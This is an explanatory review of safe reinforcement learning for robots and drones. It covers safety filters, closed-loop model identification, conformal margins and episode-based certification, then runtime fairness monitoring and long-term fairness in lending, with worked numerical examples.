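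The method was tested on three problems in the plane. Inside a disc, the original design trapped some robots at a point on the edge, but no trapping point was observed after tuning. With one round obstacle, a linear controller always leaves at least one point where the robot can stop, but tuning made that point unstable, so a small disturbance frees the robot. With five elliptical obstacles, the original design had three trapping points, and after tuning every sampled path reached the goal. These systems were very simple, with the action directly setting the robot's velocity. The theory covers only linear dynamics and linear controllers, so the results do not show that the method would work for a neural-network policy.

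### Training with the filter in place

An engineer can train a policy first and add the filter afterwards, but the policy then ends up in situations that did not occur in training. When Yun and colleagues did this with the drone, every flight was safe, but the tracking error was 41% to 45% larger than when they trained the policy with the filter.

Many reinforcement learning algorithms train an actor network, which proposes actions, and a critic network, which estimates the future reward of an action. The actor learns to propose actions with higher estimates. When the filter is used during training, there are two actions at each step, the one the actor proposed and the one the system carried out. This raises the question of which action to learn from.

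Kushwaha and Biron treat the filter as part of the environment, so the critic evaluates proposed actions. The alternative is to train the critic only on executed actions, while the actor still uses it to evaluate proposed ones. Whenever the filter intervenes, that critic has to evaluate actions it has never trained on. With this alternative, their training also took about six times as long, because the filter had to solve a quadratic programme for every action used in the critic's updates.

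Rating proposed actions also has a problem, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls action aliasing. In the example at position 8, proposals of 2 and 3 are both corrected to 1, so they lead to the same next state and reward. An accurate critic therefore rates every proposal above 1 equally. If the best action is 0.5 and the actor proposes 3, these equal ratings give the actor no signal to propose less.

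Some designs make the filter the last layer of the policy network and calculate gradients through it. The executed action is $\min(u, 1)$, whose derivative is zero for every $u$ above 1, so the actor again learns nothing. With several action components, only the part perpendicular to the limit loses its gradient, so a drone whose proposed action would fly it into a wall can still learn how fast to move along the wall.

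Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable performance is the same whether the filter is in the environment or in the policy, but the two designs can learn differently. An imperfect critic may still have a slight gradient in the right direction when the filter is in the environment, whereas the gradient is exactly zero when the filter is in the policy. They compared the designs on a pendulum, a drone, a navigation task and a building's energy system, using an algorithm with deterministic actions. Putting the filter in the environment worked clearly better on all but the pendulum, and some runs with the filter in the policy failed to converge.

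The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for corrections from the reward:

$$w\,\|u_{\text{prop}} - u_{\text{exec}}\|^2.$$

With $w = 0.3$, the penalty is 1.2 for a proposal of 3 that the filter reduces to 1, and 0.3 for a proposal of 2. This pushes the actor towards actions that the filter leaves unchanged. With remedies of this kind, the best version of the filter-in-policy design matched or beat the other design on every task, but it took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. The weight $w$ needs careful tuning, since a large penalty made the pendulum policy much worse.

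Kushwaha and Biron found severe aliasing on CartPole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole. Four of their ten runs never learned, ending with returns between 8 and 32, while the others reached about 136. In a stalled run, the filter mapped 55% of the action range to a single action, and the critic's rating varied by less than 0.001 over the whole range, compared with 1.14 in a successful run. With a correction penalty of $w = 0.3$, all four runs recovered. When the researchers kept the penalty but trained the critic on executed actions, one run in ten still stalled.

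### Constraints with and without a barrier

Kushwaha and Biron's filter uses a Koopman model, which describes the state with a longer list of features, chosen so that they change almost linearly from step to step. This makes the barrier condition linear in the action, so the filter remains a small quadratic programme. After correcting margins that had failed on trained policies, they tested the filter on six tasks in which a policy has to steady a cart or drone or make it follow a path. They trained each method five times and ran 50 test episodes for each training run.

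No test episode on any of the six tasks violated a constraint that had a barrier. The filter also reduced violations during training. On the task where a drone follows a path in a vertical plane, training with the filter caused 5.7 violations per 1,000 steps, compared with 24.5 with a Lagrange multiplier.

The filter covered only constraints that had a barrier. For the drone in three dimensions, it covered altitude (and heading when hovering) but not limits on speed and tilt, among others. In each cell below, the first number is the share of episodes that broke a constraint with a barrier, and the second is the share of steps that broke any constraint.

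| Task | Filter | Lagrange multiplier | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart, steadying | 0%, 0% | 3.6%, 0.1% | 0%, 0% |
| Cart, following a path | 0%, 0% | 9.6%, 0.3% | 0%, 0% |
| 3D drone, hovering | 0%, 6.3% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| 3D drone, following a path | 0%, 12.6% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

On the drone's path-following task, the return was 213 with the filter alone, 204 with the multiplier alone and 204 with both, so the filter's advantage disappeared once the policy had to respect the remaining limits. Adding barriers for two more angles reduced the share of steps with a violation from 12.6% to 8.1% and lowered the return to 200. A barrier for forward speed failed, and 21% of episodes broke a constraint that a barrier was supposed to enforce.

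The correction penalty also affects how much a policy depends on its filter. When Kushwaha and Biron switched the filter off, their drone policies broke a protected constraint in an average of at most 2.1% of episodes on every task. In Yun and colleagues' looping task, where the path crosses the ceiling limit, the trained policy had no safe episodes without its filter. A machine that runs such a policy needs a separate fallback for when the filter fails, for example because a sensor reading arrives late or the solver returns no answer.

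## Learning from the policy's own data and certifying the result

Safety filters and stability proofs both need a model of what each action does. Engineers usually fit that model to data recorded while a controller was already running the machine. Because the controller chose every action in response to the state, the data may not show what the actions themselves do.

### When the data hide the effect of an action

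Suppose a drone's distance from its path follows $x_{k+1} = x_k + 0.5\,u_k$ and its controller sets $u_k = -x_k$, so the distance halves at each step. An engineer who does not know the dynamics fits a model to the flight log. The model $x_{k+1} = -0.5\,u_k$ fits every step exactly, because with $u_k = -x_k$ it also gives $0.5\,x_k$. But the model has the wrong sign on $u_k$, so it predicts that a larger command reduces the next distance when it actually increases it.

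| Controller | True next distance | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| $u = -x$ (in the log) | $0.5x$ | $0.5x$ |
| $u = -1.5x$ | $0.25x$ | $0.75x$ |
| $u = -0.5x$ | $0.75x$ | $0.25x$ |
| $u = 0$ | $x$ | $0$ |

An engineer who trusts this model would send a command of zero, since the model predicts that this puts the drone on its path in one step. A longer log from the same controller would not help, because every model $x_{k+1} = a\,x_k + b\,u_k$ with $a - b = 0.5$ fits it equally well. A test on held-out flights would also show no error.

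*Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) gives a similar example. If an engineer sets the input directly, they can estimate from the data both how strongly and how quickly the system responds. If a controller of unknown strength is in the loop, they can still estimate the speed, but they cannot separate the strength of the system's response from that of the controller. What an engineer can learn therefore depends on what they know about the controller and which inputs they can vary.

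### Adding excitation

The remedy is to vary the actions deliberately, which is called excitation. Suppose the drone's command is $u_k = -x_k + e_k$, where $e_k$ is random and unrelated to the state. At a distance of 1 metre with $e_k = 0.2$, the next distance is 0.6 metres, while the wrong model predicts 0.4. If the system has no noise, this one step is enough to reject the model.

With unpredictable gusts, the amount of excitation matters. If the gusts have standard deviation $\sigma_w$, the excitation has standard deviation $\sigma_e$ and the log has $N$ steps, the standard error of the estimated effect is about

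$$\frac{\sigma_w}{\sigma_e\sqrt{N}}.$$

With $\sigma_w = 0.1$ and 100 steps, an excitation of 0.02 gives a standard error of 0.5, as large as the effect. An excitation of 0.3 reduces the standard error to 0.03. The engineer would need 225 times as many steps to get the same precision with the weaker excitation. However, the stronger excitation by itself makes the drone wander about 17 centimetres from its path.

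Feedback can also bias the estimate, and more data do not correct this bias. Suppose the drone moves by $0.5u + g$ in each step, where $g$ is a gust that the log does not record. The controller senses the gust and sets $u = -g + c$, where $c$ is the excitation. If $c$ has half the standard deviation of the gusts, the effect estimated by an ordinary regression of movement on command converges to −0.3 instead of 0.5 as the log grows. The commands appear to push the drone the wrong way because large commands coincide with large gusts in the opposite direction.

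The engineer knows $c$, however, and $c$ has nothing to do with the gusts. *Finite-Time Markov-Parameter Identification of LTI Systems Using Non-Causal FIR Models* (2026) uses this to remove the bias, treating the excitation as an instrumental variable, a quantity that affects the input but is independent of the noise. In the drone example, the estimate is

$$\hat b = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(c,\ \text{movement})}{\mathrm{cov}(c,\ u)} = 0.5.$$

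### Why calibrated margins failed

Conformal prediction is a common way to set a filter's margin so that it covers the errors of the filter's model. Suppose an engineer records 99 errors and takes the 95th smallest as the margin. The next error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the margin covers it with 95% probability. This argument requires the next error to come from the same policy as the recorded ones.

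Kushwaha and Biron found that such margins failed when the policy changed. They fitted their models to flights of a trained policy with a little noise added to its actions, and set each margin to cover 95% of the errors on held-out flights. On new flights of that policy, the margins covered 94% to 96% of steps. On the policies that reinforcement learning later produced, coverage fell as low as 3% on the drone tasks. Coverage tended to be lower for policies whose actions differed more from those in the training data.

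The table compares weak excitation (noise of 0.02 to 0.05) with an excitation of 0.3. It gives the share of steps covered for the median and worst policies. Walker and HalfCheetah are simulated running robots with a speed limit.

| Task | Weak: median, worst | Strong: median, worst |
|---|---|---|
| 2D drone, hovering | 72%, 3% | 96%, 18% |
| 2D drone, following a path | 54%, 18% | 88%, 39% |
| 3D drone, hovering | 80%, 10% | 96%, 85% |
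| 3D drone, following a path | 31%, 15% | 93%, 78% |
| Walker | 23%, 7% | 64%, 29% |
| HalfCheetah | 18%, 0% | 53%, 2% |

With noise of 0.02, only about 3% of the variation in the actions was independent of the state. On the three-dimensional drone, the estimated effects of the four motors on vertical speed were off by +37%, +352%, +92% and −238%. The fourth estimate had the wrong sign, so a filter using that model to gain height would slow the fourth motor when it should speed it up. With an excitation of 0.3, the errors in a comparison on the hovering task were between −25% and +12%.

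Kushwaha and Biron also tried keeping the poor model and recalibrating the margin on a new policy's own flights. This restored coverage but made the margins 5 to 13 times larger. On one of the two drones tested, the largest correction available in one step was then only 0.71 times the margin, too little for the filter to work properly. Refitting the model to the new policy's flights worked much better, with 96% coverage on held-out data.

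Stronger excitation also caused a problem. In a rare flight that went out of control, the drone turned past 180 degrees, and its recorded heading jumped by 6.15 radians, from one end of the scale to the other. That single jump distorted the entire fit until the researchers changed how they recorded angles.

Low coverage does not always make a policy unsafe, because a model error matters only when the system is close to a limit. On the drone tasks, at most 3% of steps were that close, and the barrier condition failed on at most 0.1% of steps. Walker was close to its speed limit on 69% of steps and HalfCheetah on 99%. Coverage on those steps was 97% for Walker and 95% for HalfCheetah, but the condition still failed on 1.9% of all Walker steps and 4.8% of all HalfCheetah steps.

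### Margins that adapt

On the running robots, strong excitation was not enough, probably because the model could not represent the contact between feet and ground. Kushwaha and Biron therefore adjusted the margin $\rho$ during training. After each step,

$$\rho \leftarrow \rho + \gamma_\rho\,\big(0.95 - \text{covered}\big),$$

where "covered" is 1 if the margin covered the latest error and 0 if it did not, and $\gamma_\rho$ sets the speed of adjustment. A miss raises the margin by $0.95\,\gamma_\rho$ and a covered step lowers it by $0.05\,\gamma_\rho$, so the margin settles where it misses one step in twenty. This is integral control again, applied to the margin instead of the Lagrange multiplier.

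Replacing the fixed margin with the adaptive one reduced the share of steps on which Walker broke its speed limit from 31.9% to 2.4%, and HalfCheetah's share from 72.3% to 0.0%. Returns fell by about a sixth. The rule controls only the long-run share of misses, which could all occur in a few episodes. The margin also lags behind a policy that is still changing. Kushwaha and Biron froze the margin at the end of training, before certifying the policy.

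Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, describe a filter that estimates a range of possible safety values for each proposed action and switches to a learned safe policy when, based on that range, the action might be unsafe. In simulations of a car and a Safety Gymnasium robot, the filter allowed fewer violations than a fixed switching threshold, especially in situations unlike the training data. Huriot et al. call the guarantee soft because individual violations remain possible.

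Kushwaha and Biron's results replace those in two earlier versions of their study. After an audit, they withdrew several claims, including one of zero violations on the cart task. The corrected evaluation of one earlier learner on that task found violations on about 14% of steps. They had also reported 96.8% fewer violations for a drone following a path, but the benchmark had silently started many flights outside the angle limit, and the path required the drone to exceed its speed limit on 41% of steps. They also withdrew their conformal safety theorems because the theorems assumed that calibration and deployment data came from the same distribution.

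### An accurate estimator that destabilised its own loop

A model can be accurate on recorded data and still make a control loop perform badly. Cavallazzi, Pérez Cuadrado and Pinelli (2026), in *Offline accuracy is not enough*, studied this problem in a simulated turbulent flow over a wall. Tiny jets in the wall can reduce drag by blowing or sucking against the vertical motion of the fluid just above. A controller given exact measurements of that motion cut drag by 22.7%. Practical sensors sit on the wall, however, so the researchers trained a neural network to estimate the motion from wall friction.

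On recorded data from the ideal controller, the network's estimates correlated at 0.99 with the true motion. When the controller ran in closed loop on the network's estimates instead of the true measurement, the correlation fell below 0.5 within about five control updates and reached zero within 15 to 20. The simulation broke down shortly afterwards.

The failure began at the finest scales of the flow, where the wall sensors provide little information. The network's estimates had slightly too much energy at those scales, which made no visible difference in the offline test. In closed loop, the jets put this error into the flow. Energy at the fine scales grew about a hundredfold within ten updates and distorted the friction the network received as input, which made its next estimates worse.

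Smoothing the estimates over time only delayed the breakdown. Compared with simpler estimators, it extended the run from about 33 time units to 66, far short of the 1,000 required of a working controller, and the estimates were less accurate throughout. Smoothing would have looked like an improvement if the controller had been judged only by how long it ran.

Removing the fine scales from the jets' commands and rescaling the rest to match their energy in the training data kept the loop stable. But drag fell by only 14.6%, because the flow under this controller still differed from the flow the network had trained on. The researchers therefore retrained the network twice on data from its own closed loop.

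| Network trained on | Average drag reduction | Behaviour over 1,000 time units |
|---|---|---|
| Flow under the ideal controller | 14.6% | Declines steadily |
| Flow under the first network | 21.0% | Declines slowly |
| Flow under the second network | 19.7% | Steady |

The third network has a lower average than the second but is the only one whose performance holds steady. Of the two repairs, the filtering had to come first, because without it the first network would have been too unstable to produce useful training data.

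Retraining needed the true motion above the wall at every update, which the simulation supplied. Wall sensors do not supply it, though Cavallazzi and colleagues suggest that the procedure would suit laboratory experiments with wall sensors alone. They also tested only one flow speed and did not test how the controller recovers from large disturbances.

### Limiting how far an update moves the policy

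Recalibrating the margin after every update does not fully solve the problem, because the margin affects what the filter does, and so where the machine goes and how large the model's errors are. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) shows that a correctly calibrated margin can make a safe system unsafe.

In their example, a system must keep its position $x$ at or above zero. Its true velocity is $-(1+x)u$, but the model predicts a velocity of $u$, so it has the wrong sign. The calibration policy always sets $u = -0.3$, which moves the system away from the limit, and every calibration run is safe. Over runs of 2 time units with starting positions between 0 and 1, a margin of 1.34 covers 90% of the model's errors. A filter with this margin and a decay rate of 0.5 then requires

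$$u \ge 1.34 - 0.5\,x.$$

The filter pushes the system towards the limit, although according to the model it should push the system away, and every run crosses the limit within 0.65 time units. A larger margin would make the filter push harder in the wrong direction.

Their remedy is to include the effect of the next update in the margin. Let $r$ be the current margin and $q$ the level that covers 90% of errors under the current policy. The new margin $r'$ must satisfy

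$$r' \ge q + \kappa\,|r' - r|,$$

where $\kappa$ is the most that the model's error can grow when the margin changes by one unit. Suppose $r = 1$, $q = 0.7$ and $\kappa = 0.3$. Simply setting the margin to 0.7 would ignore how the change in the filter affects the errors. The smallest margin that satisfies the condition is 0.77. If $q$ were 1.2 instead, the margin would have to rise to 1.29.

Apart from sampling error, each update multiplies the distance to a self-consistent margin by at most $2\kappa/(1-\kappa)$, which is below 1 when $\kappa < 1/3$. The engineer must know or estimate $\kappa$, and the value given by its formula grows exponentially with the length of a run, so the bound can become too cautious for long flights. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) uses an earlier form of this condition, in which the extra margin is proportional to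 the size of the policy change.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot in a maze with 17 round obstacles. They aimed to cover the model's errors in 90% of runs. A margin calibrated once covered them in 66.8% of runs, a margin recalibrated each round without the extra term in 87.2%, and the new method in 99.8%. All three kept every run safe, so the experiment shows better coverage of model errors but not better safety.

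Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, limit the policy change directly. Their method starts from a policy $\pi_0$ that is known to be safe enough and a new policy $\pi_1$ that has been trained for performance. It then uses

$$\pi^{(\beta)}(u \mid x)\ \propto\ \min\big(\pi_1(u \mid x),\ \beta\,\pi_0(u \mid x)\big).$$

A small cap $\beta$ gives the safe policy and a large one gives the new policy. The method uses the safe policy's own records to choose the cap.

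Suppose the safe policy flies a drone fast on 10% of flights and carefully on the rest, while the new policy flies fast on 80%. In 1,000 recorded flights under the safe policy, 9 of the 900 careful flights and 10 of the 100 fast ones broke a limit. A cap of 2 gives a policy that flies fast half the time. To estimate this policy's risk, the method gives each fast flight a weight of $0.5/0.1 = 5$ and each careful one a weight of $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.56$. It also adds one imaginary violation with a weight of 5, to allow for the next flight.

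| Cap | Share of fast flights | Estimated risk, with the imaginary violation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 6.0% |
| 4 | 67% | 7.6% |
| 8 | 80% | 8.9% |

With a tolerance of 6%, the engineer can use a cap of 2. The method tries caps in ascending order and stops at the first one that fails. The method guarantees that expected risk exceeds the tolerance by at most a term that measures how much the chosen cap would change if one record were replaced.

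The guarantee is an average over situations, so the risk in a particular situation can be higher. The method also needs the probability that each policy gives to each action, and the situations must not change. The safe policy must have some chance of taking every action the new policy might take. A lender with a fixed cutoff does not meet this condition, because it never lends to applicants below the cutoff.

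In a simulated search for useful molecular sequences, Prinster and colleagues could use the cap to hold the share of infeasible proposals at a chosen level. Without it, more than 80% were infeasible. Limits somewhat above 60% gave slightly better results than no limit, probably because the search wasted fewer trials. A limit that loose is acceptable when a failure only wastes a trial, but not when it means a crash.

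### Certifying the closed loop

A margin that covers 95% of individual steps guarantees little about whole flights. Suppose a flight has 250 steps and the filter checks 8 conditions at each one, which gives 2,000 chances of a miss. Adding up the probabilities of these misses guarantees 95% safety for the whole flight if each is at most 0.0025%. A finite conformal margin at that level needs about 40,000 recorded errors. Kushwaha and Biron had too few recorded errors on all their cart and drone tasks, so the method would have required an infinite margin.

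They instead test whole episodes under the policy and filter that will be deployed. The procedure has five steps.

1. Freeze the policy and a set of basic margins, and define what counts as an unsafe episode.
2. Choose the acceptable risk, the confidence level and the number of episodes per test. Fix an order in which to try multiples of the basic margins, for example 8, 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.
3. Run new episodes with the first multiple and count the unsafe ones.
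4. Calculate how likely so few unsafe episodes would be if the true risk were exactly at the acceptable level. With 95% confidence, the multiple passes if this probability is at most 5%.
5. If it passes, test the next multiple on new episodes. Stop at the first failure and use the last multiple that passed.

For $n$ episodes, $k$ unsafe ones and an acceptable risk $\alpha$, the probability in step 4 comes from the binomial distribution:

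$$p = \sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,\alpha^i\,(1-\alpha)^{n-i}.$$

The table applies this to an acceptable risk of 5% at 95% confidence.

| Episodes | Unsafe episodes allowed | Chance of passing at a true risk of 5% | Chance of passing at a true risk of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 4.8% | 30% |
| 100 | 1 | 3.7% | 40% |
| 200 | 4 | 2.6% | 63% |
| 300 | 8 | 3.4% | 85% |

A policy can be certified with only 59 episodes, but a policy with a true risk of 2% would usually fail that test. A safe policy is more likely to pass if the test uses more episodes. Certifying much lower risks takes far more episodes. Showing a risk below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 failure-free flights, which at five minutes each is 104 days of continuous flying.

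Testing several margins does not weaken the guarantee. The procedure can return a multiple whose true risk is too high only if the first such multiple in the order passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The proof assumes only that the episodes are independent and come from the conditions in which the machine will operate. It does not assume that the model is accurate or that larger margins are safer.

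Kushwaha and Biron applied the procedure to 80 policies trained with their filter, using 300 episodes per test, and 68 were certified. Over 200 more episodes each, no certified policy was unsafe more than 4% of the time. Most of the 12 policies that failed were drone policies with true risks of about 3% or 7%. A policy with a true risk of 3% passes a 300-episode test only 45% of the time, so some of these drone policies may have met the 5% limit.

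For the running robots, a single test of the margin from training, with 200 episodes, would have certified 6 of 20 policies, while testing the full sequence of margins certified all 20. However, the certified margins reduced performance. Walker policies trained with soft actor-critic, one of the two learning algorithms in the study, earned an average return of 318 with the certified margin, compared with 2,546 before, mainly because they moved slowly.

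The order of the tests can also cause a failure. On the cart task, the largest margin left the filter with no action that satisfied all its conditions, so every policy failed the first test and the procedure stopped. The researchers then fixed a second order with smaller margins and ran new episodes, and all 20 policies passed. The second attempt doubles the allowed chance of a wrong certificate, from 5% to 10%.

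The procedure also works for policies trained without a filter. Of 120 such policies, 78 passed a single test without modification, and 114 passed when a filter was added after training and several margins were tested.

A certificate covers only the events that the engineer counted as unsafe. Kushwaha and Biron counted only violations of constraints that had a barrier, so a certified policy for the three-dimensional drone could still break its limits on speed and tilt.

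### What voids a certificate

A certificate applies to one fixed combination of policy, filter and margin, so it no longer holds if the engineer retrains the policy or lets the margin keep adapting. It also depends on the starting states and operating conditions in the test episodes.

The hovering policies for the three-dimensional drone show how quickly a certificate can fail. All five policies trained with soft actor-critic and the filter received a certificate without any margin. The table shows the share of flights that broke a protected constraint when conditions changed, with the filter at its ordinary margin.

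| Condition | Filter | Lagrange multiplier | Fixed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Actions delayed by one step | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Constant downward force, 3% of weight | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Drone 5% lighter | 26% | 0% | 0% |
| Drone 5% heavier | 100% | 100% | 65% |

The heavier drone lacked spare thrust, which a better model could not provide. But for the lighter drone, replacing the learned model with an exact model of the normal drone reduced unsafe flights from 26% to 4%.

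An engineer who expects such changes can include them in the test. Kushwaha and Biron drew one of six conditions at random for each episode, including the heavier and lighter drones. Of 20 drone policies, 19 received a certificate, and most of those for the three-dimensional drone needed 2 to 8 times the ordinary margin. A larger margin keeps the drone further from the floor. If the barrier is the height above the floor and the decay rate is 0.5, the filter allows steady hovering only at or above twice the margin. For the three-dimensional drone, the share of unsafe flights across this mixture of conditions fell from 19.3% to 1.0%.

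A certificate for a mixture of conditions may not hold for each of them. With the certified margins, up to 16% of flights with the heavier drone were still unsafe. If one flight in six uses the heavier drone, those flights add less than 3 percentage points to the overall risk, so the policy can pass a 5% test. An operator who always flies with the extra weight would face a risk of up to 16%. On the cart task, no margin passed the mixed test, because a one-step delay alone made too many episodes unsafe.

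### Monitoring after deployment

Since conditions can change without warning, the operator needs to keep measuring after deployment. Prinster and colleagues recommend monitoring whether the situations in which a policy is used have shifted, and recalibrating if they have. When the policy makes decisions about people, the operator may also want to monitor a quantity that those decisions change.

*Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) presents a monitor for the gap between two groups' average credit scores. The monitor receives each applicant's score and group, the bank's decision and any repayment or default. It does not require the bank's policy or the applicants' chances of repaying, so an outside body could run it.

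The difficulty is that the average moves while the monitor is measuring it. If repayment raises a borrower's score by one point, it raises the average of a group of $N$ people by $1/N$, and a default lowers it by the same amount. The monitor subtracts all earlier changes from each new score, averages the results to estimate the group's starting average, and then adds the changes back. With $x_s$ as the score of the $s$-th applicant and $\Delta_s$ as the change that follows, the estimate after $t$ applicants is

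$$\hat E_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{s=1}^{t}\Big(x_s - \sum_{r=1}^{s-1}\Delta_r\Big) + \sum_{s=1}^{t-1}\Delta_s.$$

Suppose a group has 10 members and the first three applicants have scores of 6, 4 and 8. The first two repay, and each repayment raises the group's average by 0.1. Subtracting the increases that came before each score gives 6, 3.9 and 7.8, which average 5.9. Adding back the total increase of 0.2 gives an estimate of 6.1 for the group's current average.

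The monitor also calculates a confidence interval for the gap. At 95% confidence, with scores between 0 and 10, the interval is about ±0.6 points for 10,000 applicants from each group and ±0.19 for 100,000. A small lender might therefore wait a long time to detect a modest gap. The 95% applies at each moment separately, so an alarm that sounds the first time the interval excludes zero would have a false-alarm rate above 5%.

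Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated lending, where each update took about 3 microseconds and the estimates closely followed the true gap. In the long run, a bank that only maximised its own reward produced a smaller gap in credit scores than one that also equalised opportunity in each round of decisions, even though the second bank would have looked fairer in an audit of individual decisions.

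The monitor requires an exact model of how each repayment or default changes a score. It also assumes that every member of a group is equally likely to apply next. If people stop applying after the bank rejects them, the monitor no longer receives their scores, and its estimate describes only those who still apply.

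## Keeping decisions fair when the population responds

A monitor can show that the gap between two groups is growing, but the lender still has to decide whom to accept. Applying a fairness rule in every round of decisions can harm the group the rule should protect, as Lydia Liu and colleagues showed in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018). According to the summary of this finding in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026), rules such as demographic parity, applied repeatedly, can stall a group's progress or widen the gap, and sometimes do worse than a policy that only maximises profit.

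### How equal acceptance rates can do harm

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, use a version of Liu and colleagues' model in which repaying a loan raises a credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. For a borrower who repays with probability $p$, the expected change is

$$75p - 150(1-p) = 225p - 150,$$

which is positive only if $p$ is above 2/3. A lender that earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 5 on a default expects to make $6p - 5$, so it breaks even at $p = 5/6$. Between 2/3 and 5/6, a loan costs the lender money but helps the borrower on average. Below 2/3, both lose.

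Suppose 900 people apply from group A and 100 from group B. In group A, 80% of applicants have a 90% chance of repaying and the rest have a 40% chance. In group B, 20 people have a 90% chance, 30 have a 75% chance and 50 have a 40% chance. A lender that only maximises profit accepts 80% of group A and 20% of group B. Demographic parity requires it to accept the same share of both groups. Because group A is nine times larger, the lender makes the most profit by keeping group A at 80% and raising group B to 80%.

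| Share of group B accepted | Lender's profit on group B | Average change in group B's scores | Growth of the gap between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (profit only) | +8 | +10.5 | 31.5 |
| 50% | −7 | +16.1 | 25.9 |
| 80% (parity) | −85 | −1.9 | 43.9 |

Under parity, the lender makes 30 loans to people with a 40% chance of repaying, and 18 of them default. Their losses cancel the gains of the other 50 borrowers in group B, and the gap grows faster than it would without a fairness rule.

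Whether parity does harm depends on how much it raises group B's acceptance rate. If only half of group A had been good risks, the lender would have accepted 50% of each group, which is the best of the three rates for group B. The lender therefore has to know how likely the additional borrowers are to repay and how a default affects them.

### When lending at a loss pays off

The 30 people in group B with a 75% chance of repaying are what Jabbari and Wang call investment candidates. The lender loses 0.5 on average on a first loan to one of them. Suppose that repaying raises the borrower's chance of repaying to 90% from then on, and that the lender stops after any default. The second loan then adds $0.75 \times 0.4 = 0.30$ to expected profit and the third adds $0.75 \times 0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.27$. Lending therefore has an expected profit of 0.07 over three rounds, but a lender that considers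 only the current round refuses the applicant.

Jabbari and Wang measure this difference with the price of fairness, the largest share of its profit that a lender can lose by respecting a fairness limit. Their limit requires the groups' average scores to differ by at most $\alpha$ after the decisions. Over a single round, the price approaches 100% as $\alpha$ approaches zero, even when the two groups start with almost identical scores. They prove that simple investment policies can make the price small over many rounds.

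The conditions for this long-run result are demanding. In one version, the lender drops anyone who defaults, and the other borrowers must almost never default. With scores from 0 to 100 and a 10-point advantage for group A, those borrowers' chance of default can be at most 10% divided by a large constant. In the other version, the price falls to zero, but the lender must make many loans to each person before updating the score. If a success adds 2 points and a failure subtracts 1, a horizon of 100 rounds requires about 70 loans per update. In both versions, the lender never lends to people whose loans would hurt both sides, so the tolerance $\alpha$ must be wide enough to allow for them.

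The simulation results are more encouraging than the theorems. The simulation followed a million artificial borrowers for 100 rounds. Their chance of repaying rose steadily with their score, which violates one of the proof's conditions. The investment policy still reduced the gap and earned more than the three alternatives, one of which maximised immediate profit.

Valdrighi and colleagues ask whether a fairer policy can recover its cost after one round. In a simple example, an applicant's repayment probability is exactly the lender's break-even point of 5/6, and repaying the first loan would raise it to 90%. The first loan earns nothing on average. If the borrower repays, which happens with probability 5/6, the next loan earns 0.4 on average. If the borrower defaults, the lender rejects their next application. Accepting the applicant is therefore worth 0.33 to the lender, although its estimated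 value in a test on existing data would be zero.

They tested this with American credit-score data for white and Black applicants. A lender chose its cutoffs by minimising a weighted sum of its own loss and the rejection rate of the worse-off group. They computed the best cutoffs for 200 weights on fairness and evaluated each policy on the population it would produce. For every weight below a certain level, some fairer policy was better on at least one of the two measures and worse on neither.

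| Points gained by repaying | Smallest weight worth choosing | Cutoff for Black applicants at that weight |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 0.09 | 620 |
| 75 | 0.19 | 580 |
| 150 | 0.27 | 550 |

Without any weight on fairness, the cutoff for Black applicants was about 655. The cutoff for white applicants stayed the same in all three cases.

The advantage disappeared when the lender tried to equalise the two rejection rates instead. The lender then also raised the cutoff for white applicants, from about 600 to 700 at a weight near 0.4. White applicants made up 88% of the population, so the lost business outweighed the gain from Black applicants, and ignoring fairness gave the lowest loss.

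A policy that benefits the lender may not benefit borrowers. In another test, scores could only fall, and only after a default. When the lender measured its loss by the accuracy of its decisions, lending more to Black applicants seemed to improve its results. The additional borrowers often defaulted and their scores dropped, so rejecting them later counted as a correct decision. A loss based on money earned and lost did not reward this. In the tests shown in the table, a rejection also lowered an applicant's score by 50 points. Since repaying raised the score by 75 points, applicants with at least a 44% chance of repaying had a better expected score with a loan than with a rejection. The threshold is 67% in Liu and colleagues' model, where rejection leaves the score unchanged.

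### The population as the state

A lender that wants to plan over many rounds without knowing how people will respond has to learn their response while it lends. Yin, Raab and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics*, express this as a constrained Markov decision process. The state $s_k$ is the whole population, described by the joint distribution of features, qualification and group. The action $a_k$ is a classifier, such as a pair of cutoffs, and the dynamics determine how the population changes in response. With $\ell$ for the classifier's average loss and $D$ for the disparity between groups, both between 0 and 1, the policy solves

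$$\min_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{H}\ell(s_k,a_k)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{H}D(s_k,a_k)\Big]\le d.$$

Because the problem includes the dynamics, the disparity $D$ can compare qualification rates as well as acceptance rates.

Their algorithm, L-UCBFair, learns over $K$ episodes of $H$ rounds each. It divides the possible classifiers into small regions and repeats four steps.

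1. Estimate the future reward and future fairness of each region by linear regression on all past rounds.
2. Add a bonus where the estimate is uncertain, so that the algorithm tries classifiers it knows little about.
3. Draw a region at random, favouring those with a high sum of reward and $\nu$ times fairness, and use a random classifier from it.
4. After each episode, raise the multiplier $\nu$ if estimated fairness is too low and reduce it otherwise, without exceeding a fixed cap.

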